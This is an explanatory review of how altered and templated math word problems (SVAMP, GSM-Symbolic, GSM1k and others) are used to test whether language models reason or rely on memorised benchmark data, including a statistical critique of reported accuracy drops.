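# Templated and perturbed math problems as probes of how language models reason

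## What changed math problems are meant to test

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word, piece of a word or number) at a time. Engineers train it on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and then measure its abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Mathematics suits benchmarks because a program can check a final number. But a model with a high score may have worked the problems out, or its training text may have contained the same problems with their solutions. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by altering benchmark problems (new names, new numbers, an extra step, an irrelevant sentence) and comparing a model's accuracy before and after. The accuracy drop is the model's accuracy on the original problems minus its accuracy on the altered ones, in percentage points.

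### Three benchmarks

Three collections from 2021 supply most of the problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems that human writers composed for OpenAI. These are grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps and need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one problem, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6 of the 96 cookies.

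SVAMP is simpler and was built as a set of altered problems. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) took 100 problems of fourth-grade level or below from an older collection, ASDiv-A, and varied them by hand to make 1,000. In their first example, Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. Jack gives Mary 3, and the question is how many he has now, which is 5. If the question is about Mary instead, the answer is 8. If Mary gives Jack 3 pens, he has 11. Changing only the order of the sentences leaves the answer at 5.

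The best system that Patel and colleagues tested, a specialised network that turns a word problem into an equation, solved 82.2% of ASDiv-A and 43.8% of SVAMP. That drop is hard to interpret, because many SVAMP problems need a different operation from the problem they came from. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers deleted the question from each ASDiv-A problem and left only the story, and the same type of network still solved 64.4%. It can hardly have been working those problems out, since a story about Jack's and Mary's pens has no answer without a question.

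*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder test. MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One problem asks how many different pairs Tom can pick from six marbles, of which three are yellow and look the same and the others are red, green and blue. The answer is 7, because there is one pair of yellows and there are six pairs of different colours. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH.

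None of this is hard for current models. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reported that leading models already scored about 95% on GSM8K, and *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates GSM8K a saturated legacy benchmark. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score too close to its ceiling, and to one another, to be ranked reliably. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined. MATH seems to be saturated too. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, though developers can have other reasons for leaving a benchmark out.

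Altered problems have remained useful for research longer than the originals. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) starts with problems that a model gets right on every attempt and looks for rewrites that lower its accuracy.

### One problem, four changes

The problem about Beth's cookies can illustrate what the usual changes do. The original is the base problem, and any changed version is a variant. The base problem has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each.

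| Change | Example | New answer | What stays fixed | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Farah bakes, instead of Beth | 6 | Method, numbers, answer | One word |
| Number | 6 batches instead of 4 | 9 | Method, wording | Intermediate values, answer |
| Added step | Each person then eats 2; how many are left? | 4 | The first three steps | Length of the method, answer |
| Distractor | Beth also bakes 3 loaves of bread | 6 | Method, relevant numbers, answer | Length of the text, one number too many |

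A template replaces the name Beth and the numbers 4, 2 and 16 with variables, and each way of filling in the variables easily gives a new instance of the problem. The template also includes conditions that keep the problem solvable. Without them, an instance could have 5 batches, which would give each person 7.5 cookies in what the writer intended as a whole-number problem.

Some changes are smaller than any in the table. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K, of which 341 differ only in the characters' names and 336 only in how a number is written ("60%" becomes "60 percent"). The arithmetic is the same within each pair, so it cannot explain why a model fails only the variant. The study counts a "flip" whenever a model solves the original but misses the variant, which leaves out the problems that go from wrong to right.

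### The inference

New names, new numbers and distractors do not change the method of solution, so a solver that uses the method should score the same on the base problems and on their variants. Most of these tests rest on that reasoning. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) states it outright, and treats the relative fall in accuracy as a scale from true reasoning at 0 to full memorisation at 100. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* makes a similar judgement when it labels problems that the model has solved. It labels a problem "robust" if no kind of rewrite lowers the score by more than 10 points, and "spurious" if some kind lowers it by 25 or more.

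The inference is sound only if the variants are as hard as the base problems in every other respect, and only if a solver with the right method carries it out equally well each time. Neither condition is guaranteed. A solver that understands Beth's problem and gets each step right 98% of the time will score about 94% over three steps. If larger numbers lower its reliability to 95% a step, it will score about 86%, a drop of 8 points, even though it uses the same correct method. A drop after adding a step is even weaker evidence of poor understanding, because the solver has more steps to get right. At 95% a step, a fourth step lowers the score from 86% to 81% with no lapse in understanding.

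Equal scores on the original and changed problems do not prove that a model is reasoning, since it may have trained on many problems with the same pattern.

### What else can cause a drop

A model may score lower on changed problems for at least six reasons other than an inability to reason: memorised items, harder arithmetic, misread text, ambiguous wording, answer format and chance. Several can apply to the same experiment.

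Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, would raise a model's score on base problems but not on variants. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for it directly in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and letting them continue. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any of the problems in a newer set, so good guessing is unlikely to explain Qwen's result.

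Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, instead commissioned 1,205 new problems, GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. The two sets were hard to tell apart. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for blind guessing. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, and models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps. The leading models of 2024 showed hardly any gap. A model that has memorised some test items can still be able to solve others like them. The small model Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

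New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found calculation errors so common that they trained their models to use a calculator. Zhang and colleagues discarded some of their new problems because the answers were slightly larger than those in GSM8K. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) separate formulation, which turns the words into a mathematical expression, from calculation, which works out its value. A score based on the final answer combines the two. For example, if Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, formulation gives 12 × (50/60) and calculation gives 10.

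When a model misreads a problem's text, the result is an error of formulation. Patel and colleagues built a deliberately crude network without information about word order and found that it usually put its weight on a single word. When a problem said that John delivered 3 letters at every house and that there were 8 houses, the network correctly multiplied. When the problem kept the 3 letters per house but gave a total of 24 letters and asked how many houses he had visited, the network again put its weight on "every" and produced 3 × 24 = 72. Whether that is a failure of reading or of reasoning depends partly on how the terms are defined.

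Some benchmark problems are themselves flawed. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K items contained serious errors. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every problem that at least one leading model got wrong, and found more. From samples of 300, they removed 26 GSM8K items and 27 SVAMP items as badly written, although their summary figure for GSM8K is lower, at 5%. One discarded item begins with ten cow stalls and ends with twenty. Rewriting a problem can add or repair such a flaw. Srivastava and colleagues describe a MATH item, √(3x + 6) = x + 2, whose official answer is 1, although −2 is also a solution. Some models gave the official answer but failed on corrected variants. In such a case, the drop in accuracy reflects an error in the answer key, and possibly the models' memorization of it.

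Answer format matters because a program marks the responses. The program Zhang and colleagues used takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it marks a correct solution wrong if the response ends on some other number. They had people re-read a selection of the rejected responses, and their findings hardly changed. This check takes little work, and a drop in accuracy that nobody has checked this way deserves less trust.

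Scores also vary by chance. A score s on n problems has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about √(s(1 − s)/n). At 90% accuracy, this is 0.8 points on the whole GSM8K test set and 3 points on 100 problems, the number that *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned into templates. The difference between scores on two independent sets of 100 has a standard error of more than 4 points, so a 5-point drop on a single set of that size would not be unusual by chance alone.

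### Changing one factor at a time

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) tried to separate some of these causes in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, before the better-known experiments began. They divided a word problem into its operands (the numbers), its operations and the rest of its wording. The operands and operations together determine the correct result. If a solver works properly, the numbers should affect its answer only by changing the correct result, and the rest of the wording should not affect the answer at all.

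To measure this, the researchers change a problem's numbers in two ways, one that preserves the correct result and one that changes it. A school with 13 buildings of 10 classrooms each has 130 classrooms, and so does a school with 65 buildings of 2, so the model should give the same answer to both. They call this robustness. When 87 candies for 29 friends become 35 candies for 5 friends, the correct result changes from 3 to 7, and the model's answer should change accordingly. They call this sensitivity. They test changes in wording the same way. For example, 6 cases of 17 T-shirts and 17 friends paying 6 tickets each both come to 102.

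The experiment used 437 two-operand and 307 three-operand templates from SVAMP and two older collections. Its main comparison covered thirteen GPT-type models. Most of the smaller models changed their answers almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci-003 did much better on two-operand problems, where it changed its answer in 17% of cases where the correct answer stayed the same, but it did so in 87% of such cases on three-operand problems.

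It is unclear how much this shows about reasoning. Problems with the same answer may not be equally difficult, as 13 × 10 and 65 × 2 suggest, and the framework assumes that the models had not seen the problems before. The prompts also ended just before the answer ("the number of classrooms that the school has is"), and the researchers scored the next token, so Davinci-003 had to carry out two operations without writing down the first result.

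### Inside the model

That restriction matters because of how these networks compute. A model splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the lists in order, and each layer adds its output to what is already there. The running sum at each token's position is called the residual stream. The model uses the sum at the last position to score every possible next token. One such run, called a forward pass, yields one token. A model that writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate working before the answer, makes many passes, and every result it writes down becomes input for later passes. A 6-billion-parameter model that Cobbe and colleagues trained solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems with written steps and 5.2% without. Activation patching tests which internal states matter during a pass. *How to use and interpret activation patching*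 (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one state with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, the copied state carries information about the landmark, because the prompts differ in nothing else. Word problems from a single template suit this method because two of them can differ in just one number or one verb.

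## GSM-Symbolic: new numbers and names in 100 school problems

In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic, the best-known templated benchmark, by turning 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. They tested 25 language models, and most scored lower on it than on the original problems. The researchers suggested that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training data. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

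### How to write a template

In one base problem, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62. How many balls came in the tube? The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

In the template, Sophie's name can be any from a list, and her nephew can also be a cousin or brother. The variables x, y and z are the numbers of blocks, animals and rings, and each can be any whole number from 5 to 99. The total can be from 100 to 499 and the answer from 85 to 199, and x + y + z + answer must equal the total. A program picks values that meet these conditions and fills them into both the problem and a worked solution, so every instance comes with a correct answer. For example, with 47 blocks, 63 animals, 25 rings and a total of 250, the tube holds 115 balls. Many templates also include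 a divisibility condition so that the answers are whole numbers.

The researchers then checked the templates, mostly by program. The program checked that each template's text contained none of the original values, and that putting those values back satisfied the conditions and gave the original answer. People read 10 random instances of each template. After testing the models, the researchers rechecked every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. That should catch most wrong answer keys, but it misses an unclear question if two of the 25 models happen to give the intended answer.

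The new numbers may not be as easy as the old ones. In the toy template, as printed in the paper, the original total (62) and answer (14) satisfy the equation but lie below the permitted ranges, so every instance has a larger total and answer than Sophie's problem. The researchers wanted to test logic rather than arithmetic and tried to stay close to GSM8K's numbers, but they had to widen the ranges to get enough valid instances. They acknowledged that GSM-Symbolic has more three-digit answers than GSM8K but considered the change unimportant. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, compared the whole numbers in all the instances with those in the 100 base problems and found a clear shift towards larger values, with the two distributions differing by up to 12 percentage points.

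### The main results

Each of the 100 templates produced 50 problems, for 5,000 in total. The researchers grouped these into 50 sets of 100, each with one problem from every template, so each model has 50 scores on GSM-Symbolic and one on the base problems. They tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and four models from OpenAI.

Every prompt began with the same eight short solved examples and then asked the model to work step by step. In one example, which Długosz and colleagues reprint, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. This removes one source of chance, so a model that answers two instances differently must be responding to the changed text. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview did not offer this setting, and their answers to the same prompt varied.

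The table gives results for six of the models, in percent. The standard deviation measures how much a model's score varied across the 50 sets.

| Model | 100 base problems | GSM-Symbolic, mean (standard deviation) | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 (3.5) | 11.5 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 (3.0) | 7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 (3.4) | 5.9 |
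| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 (1.8) | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 (1.9) | 0.1 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 (2.9) | −0.6 |

Scores on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, although chance alone produces wide gaps between sets of only 100 problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues put more weight on how each model's score on the original problems compared with its GSM-Symbolic mean. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was more than one standard deviation from that mean, usually above it. The team offered contamination as one explanation.

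Whether every model does worse on GSM-Symbolic, as the paper states, depends on which GSM8K problems are used for comparison. The paper's chart of accuracy drops uses each model's score on the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems. By that measure, GPT-4o drops 0.3 points, o1-mini 0.6 and Llama3-8b-instruct 1.3. The fairer comparison is with the 100 problems the templates came from. By that measure, Llama3-8b-instruct improves slightly and o1-mini rises from 93.0% to 94.5%.

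Arithmetic errors may account for some of the larger drops. The researchers extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's responses and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. They took this as evidence that calculation was not the problem. But at those rates, the model would get all the arithmetic right in a four-equation solution 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic, a difference of about 2 points. The model's accuracy fell 7.9 points, so most of the drop remains unexplained.

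### Repeated rows

The full table of results appears to contain an error. It includes pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, and instruction-tuned versions (marked "it" or "instruct"), which have been trained further to follow requests. For five models (Gemma2b, Gemma-7b, Gemma2-2b, Gemma2-9b and Llama3-8b), the pretrained version has exactly the same GSM-Symbolic mean and standard deviation as the instruction-tuned version.

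In three of the pairs, the GSM8K scores are identical too. In the other two they are far apart:

| Model | 100 base problems | GSM-Symbolic, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 50.0 | 25.6 (3.25) |
| Gemma-7b-it | 33.0 | 25.6 (3.25) |
| Llama3-8b | 61.0 | 74.6 (2.94) |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 (2.94) |

With new names and numbers, Gemma-7b's reported accuracy falls by 24.4 points and Llama3-8b's rises by 13.6. It is much more likely that someone entered one version's result in the rows for both the base and instruction-tuned models than that these changes are real. The results probably belong to the instruction-tuned versions, since the paper's histograms give the Gemma2-9b and Llama3-8b figures for those. The paper that Mirzadeh and colleagues published at ICLR and a later revision both repeat the rows without explaining them, and the published chart of accuracy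 drops omits both Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b.

Długosz and colleagues reran both versions of Gemma-7b and found a statistically significant change for the instruction-tuned version but not for the pretrained one. They would very likely have noticed a real drop of 24 points. The rows for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are best ignored. The table has at most 20 separate GSM-Symbolic results, not 25, which also weakens the count of 21 models out of 25.

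### Names, numbers and both

To find out which changes matter, the researchers made versions with only new names (of people, places, foods and currencies), only new numbers, or both. They printed the mean accuracies for six models:

| Model | Base problems | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
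| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Changing only the names did not lower scores on average, and five of the six models did slightly better. Changing only the numbers lowered the mean score for four models. Changing both lowered it for five, by 5 to 8 points.

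This fits contamination fairly well, since a memorised answer stays correct when only the names change, but not when the numbers change. It also fits the possibility that the new numbers made the arithmetic harder, since names don't affect the calculations. Neither explanation easily accounts for Phi-3-medium. Its accuracy didn't fall with new numbers and rose with new names, yet it fell 6.5 points when both changed. Perhaps the old names triggered a memorised method even when the numbers were new, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

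### The argument for pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process in which a person or machine uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. The novelty requirement excludes remembered answers and the imitation of steps seen before. Their proposed alternative is pattern matching, in which a model finds problems in its training data that resemble the new one and follows their solutions. On their account, this matching can go beyond word-for-word memory to fairly abstract sequences of steps and still fall short of formal reasoning.

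Since all instances of a template need the same steps, the researchers expect a model that truly reasons to do equally well on all of them, as a schoolchild who understands the mathematics would. Instead, the models' scores vary, and they usually fall when the numbers change. They fall further when a problem has more clauses or an irrelevant statement. This would happen if models relied on a problem's resemblance to examples they had seen, because each change makes the problem less like those examples. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, drawing on earlier work that linked models' accuracy to how often similar material occurred in training.

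In the later revision, they make the expectation more precise for problems in which only the names change. A true reasoner should solve either every renamed version of a problem or none, depending on whether it can solve the base problem. They compare this to a student who can do all grade-school problems and no high-school ones. On a test with ten of each, that student scores exactly 10 every time, whereas someone with an even chance on every question would score 10 only on average. Gemma2-9b, however, solved some renamed versions of a problem and failed others.

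The change in results when only the names change is GSM-Symbolic's best evidence, because a new name leaves the arithmetic unchanged. It shows that the model is inconsistent, but a solver with the right method can be inconsistent too. The researchers concede that people make slips but believe these are very rare on such simple problems, though they did not test any people.

The definition also limits what the test can show. If imitating familiar steps is not reasoning, then even a perfect score on GSM-Symbolic would not demonstrate reasoning, because each instance uses the steps of a public problem that the model may have seen. The test could only provide evidence against reasoning. The distinction between imitation and reasoning is also hard to draw in practice, since a pupil who has learned to subtract the known parts from a total, and does so with new numbers, is following a familiar pattern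 too. GSM-Symbolic can measure how reliably a model applies a pattern, and the models of 2024 differed greatly in this respect. GPT-4o's 0.1-point drop does not support a conclusion about language models in general.

### New problems instead of new numbers

GSM1k, the set of 1,205 new problems from Zhang and colleagues, also tests for contamination, but its problems resemble GSM8K's only in style and difficulty. A GSM-Symbolic instance keeps the story and method of its base problem, so a model that has learned the original solution still has an advantage on it.

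The new problems therefore have to match GSM8K in difficulty. Writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without help from a language model. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers disagreed. After this and a further review, 1,375 of 2,108 problems remained. The researchers then cut the set to 1,205 so that its answers matched GSM8K's in magnitude. GSM-Symbolic does not take this precaution.

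Fourteen people also tried to solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets, but these models are weak and solve few problems from either.

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new GSM1k problems at almost every size. Google's Gemma models dropped less, and the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models hardly dropped at all. The pattern on GSM-Symbolic is broadly similar, with clear drops for most Phi, Mistral and Gemma models and almost none for GPT-4o. Larger numbers cannot easily explain the GSM1k result, so part of the Phi and Mistral models' drop on GSM-Symbolic probably comes from familiarity with GSM8K.

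A model can be familiar with a test even if the test problems did not leak into its training data. Across models, Zhang and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation, 0.36, between the drop in a model's score on GSM1k and the probability it assigned to GSM8K's text. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned that text a fairly low probability. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet those models showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or chose the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K.

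They also noticed that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. It seems unlikely that the company kept test problems out of the training data for its largest model alone. They think it more likely that a sufficiently capable model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has seen some of them before.

### Scores since 2025

GSM-Symbolic soon became too easy to separate strong models. In *Adaptive Coopetition*, Huang, Miin and colleagues (2025) developed a method for making several models work together. Their preliminary tests with DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemma-3-27b-it and GPT-4o showed that both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic were already saturated, so they moved to a harder collection, DeepMath-103K. Their comparison systems scored 37% to 44% on it.

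*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 base problems. It covers OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of them among the best models today. The stronger models handled most changes of wording and format, but GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when a lot of context was added.

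## How much variation chance alone produces

GSM-Symbolic produced two results that chance could partly explain. Gemma2-9b's accuracy differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets of 100 problems, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Most models also scored lower on average than they had on the 100 base problems. The researchers originally judged both results by eye. In an ICLR blog post, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) used the published averages to calculate how much variation chance alone would produce. They concluded that the spread was about as large as expected, and that the evidence for a drop was weak for almost every individual model.

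### The spread between sets

Suppose a model solves a random instance of template t with probability p_t. A set contains one instance of each of T templates, and the model's accuracy is its number of correct answers divided by T. An answer that scores 1 with probability p_t and 0 otherwise has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of p_t(1 − p_t). The instances are independent of one another, so their variances add up, and dividing the total by T² gives the variance of the accuracy:

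Var(accuracy) = (1/T²) × Σ p_t(1 − p_t)

Let p be the mean of all the p_t. By the definition of variance, the mean of p_t² is p² + Var(p_t). The mean of p_t(1 − p_t) is therefore p − p² − Var(p_t), and the formula becomes:

Var(accuracy) = [p(1 − p) − Var(p_t)] / T

If all templates are equally hard, Var(p_t) is zero and this is the ordinary binomial formula, which also describes the number of heads in T tosses of a biased coin. If some templates are harder than others, scores vary less. A template that the model always solves adds one correct answer to every set, and one that it never solves adds none, so neither makes scores differ between sets.

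Gemma2-9b averaged 79.1%, so p(1 − p) is 0.791 × 0.209 = 0.165. If all 100 templates were equally hard, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, but the reported figure is 2.99. Putting that into the formula gives Var(p_t) = 0.165 − 0.089 = 0.076, so the model's success probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.28 across templates. Many mixtures of easy and hard templates would fit these figures. For example, a model would average 79% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points if it always solved 60 templates, never solved 5, and solved the other 35 about 55% of the time.

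The gap between the best and worst sets follows from the standard deviation. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution differ by about 4.5 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation of 3 points therefore gives an expected gap of a little over 13 points, close to the reported gap of more than 12. Phi-3.5-mini's standard deviation of 3.4 points gives an expected gap of about 15 points, which matches its reported gap.

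The table applies the formula to six models.

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation if all templates were equally hard | Reported standard deviation | Implied spread of p_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 30.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.28 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.19 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 82.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.18 |
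| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.12 |

The values in the last column are rough estimates. With only 50 sets, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about 16% below the measured value to 25% above it, so Gemma2-9b's 0.28 could plausibly be anything from 0.16 to 0.32. But for every model in the GSM-Symbolic results, scores vary less than the binomial formula predicts. Ivanova and colleagues also noticed this and suggested that differences between templates were the likely reason. They used the simpler binomial formula because GSM-Symbolic did not report results for each template.

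Scores vary more on GSM-Symbolic's harder versions, which add one or two clauses to each problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that this is because pattern matching becomes harder as problems grow. Ivanova and colleagues replied that chance variation also increases, since it depends on p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, and this grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. This is correct but does not account for the whole increase. As Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy falls from 79.1% to 68.1% and then 41.8%, the standard deviation expected from chance rises from 4.1 to 4.7 and 4.9 points, while the reported one rises from 3.0 to 4.8 and 6.0. With 100 independent problems, chance alone gives a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Phi-3.5-mini also exceeds that limit, with 6.3 points on the hardest version. One possible explanation is that the harder sets contained fewer distinct templates, since 50 templates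 would raise the limit to 7.1 points.

### What counts as chance

In the later revision of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they view reasoning differently. Their ideal reasoner solves either every renamed version of a problem or none, so it would score the same on every set of renamed problems. On this view, any variation counts against a model, even if a binomial formula predicts it.

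The variance formula covers both positions. If every p_t is 0 or 1, the mean of p_t² equals p, so Var(p_t) equals p(1 − p) and the variance of the accuracy is zero. If every p_t equals p, as in Ivanova and colleagues' simplified model, the variance of the accuracy is at its maximum. Gemma2-9b lies roughly halfway between these two cases. Its p(1 − p) is 0.165, of which 46% comes from differences between templates and 54% from inconsistency within templates. The two sides disagree about whether inconsistency within a template is ordinary error or a failure to reason, not about these numbers.

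Długosz and colleagues reran the experiment on 20 open models and counted the templates on which a model answered all 51 versions (one base problem and 50 variants) correctly or all 51 incorrectly. Out of 100 templates, Gemma-2-27b-it was consistent in this way on 56, Gemma-2-9b-it on 42 and the pretrained Gemma-7b on only 10. New numbers as well as new names could cause the inconsistency on the remaining templates, but the argument about the ideal reasoner applies only to new names.

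The ideal that Mirzadeh and colleagues use is also very strict. If a solver understood every problem but slipped on 2% of them, its scores on 50 sets would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points and a range of about 6 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their idealised distributions "might seem extreme". They leave the choice of assumptions to the reader and acknowledge that they should have stated their own more clearly from the start.

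Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using greedy decoding to remove chance from an experiment. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test. If the model samples its answers, these probabilities have a variance of 1/12. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into a certain success and every probability below it into a certain failure, which triples the variance between questions to 1/4. It thus moves the uncertainty from repeated answers to the same question into differences between questions.

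Greedy decoding could make a model look more sensitive to names in GSM-Symbolic than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct next step a probability of 51% in a problem about Sophie and 49% in the same problem about Olivia, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to one wrong step. Greedy decoding would always produce the right step for Sophie and the wrong one for Olivia. The name would change the answer, but only because the model was almost undecided in both cases. Sampling many answers to each problem would distinguish such near-ties from a larger effect of the name.

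### Testing the drop

Showing that a model does better on base problems than on their variants requires comparing two averages, one of which comes from only 100 problems. Inconsistency within a template does not show such a difference.

Ivanova and colleagues put a 95% Wilson interval around each model's base score, which contains every true accuracy for which the observed score would be within 1.96 binomial standard deviations of the expected score. Llama3-8b-instruct solved 74 of the 100 base problems, so its interval runs from about 65% to 82%. Its scores on the 50 GSM-Symbolic sets run from about 69% to 81%. Gemma2-9b solved 87, giving an interval from 79.0% to 92.2%, and its GSM-Symbolic average of 79.1% is just inside that range.

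They then ran Fisher's exact test on each model. With the total number of correct answers held fixed, the test calculates how often chance would divide them at least as unevenly between the base problems and the variants. At the usual 5% threshold, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) and one did significantly better (Llama3-8b). But Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are the two pretrained models whose rows appear to contain another model's results. When Długosz and colleagues reran them, Gemma-7b went from 48.0% on the base problems to 47.7% on the variants, and Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%. The only credible significant results left are the drops for Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2.

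Mirzadeh and colleagues got a very different result from a one-sample t-test, which checks whether the average of the 50 GSM-Symbolic scores differs from a fixed number, here the base score. The difference was significant for every model they examined except Llama3-8b and GPT-4o. The average of 50 scores is very precise. For Gemma2-9b, its standard error is 2.99/√50 = 0.42 points, so any base score more than about 0.9 points away would count as significantly different. The test treats the base score as exact, although another 100 original problems could easily have produced a score several points higher or lower. Ivanova and colleagues recommend a two-sample test, which allows for error in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be statistically significant under those assumptions.

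"Not significant" means little here, because the comparison can detect only large drops. According to Miller's formula, the smallest true difference that an experiment will detect 80% of the time at the 5% threshold is (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error of the difference. Near 80% accuracy, a score on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, and the sampling error from the 5,000 variants adds little. The smallest detectable drop is therefore about 11 points. A true drop of 5 points would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. Most of the drops that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported are smaller than 11 points, so Fisher's test would have missed many of them even if they were real.

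Comparing each base problem with its own variants would be more sensitive. A hard template lowers both scores, so pairing them removes differences between templates from the error. For Gemma2-9b, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.1 points to 3.0, which is nearly the same as the standard deviation of its scores between sets. In effect, the paired comparison treats the base problems as a fifty-first set and tests whether their score is unusual among the others. Gemma2-9b's 7.9-point drop is 1.9 standard errors without pairing and 2.6 with it, so it passes the 5% threshold only with pairing.

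With 100 templates, even a paired comparison reaches 80% power only if the true drop is at least about 8.5 points. Generating more variants of each template hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only one original of each problem. Reliably detecting a 3-point drop would take roughly 800 templates, and templates for all 1,319 GSM8K test problems would make drops of about 2.3 points detectable.

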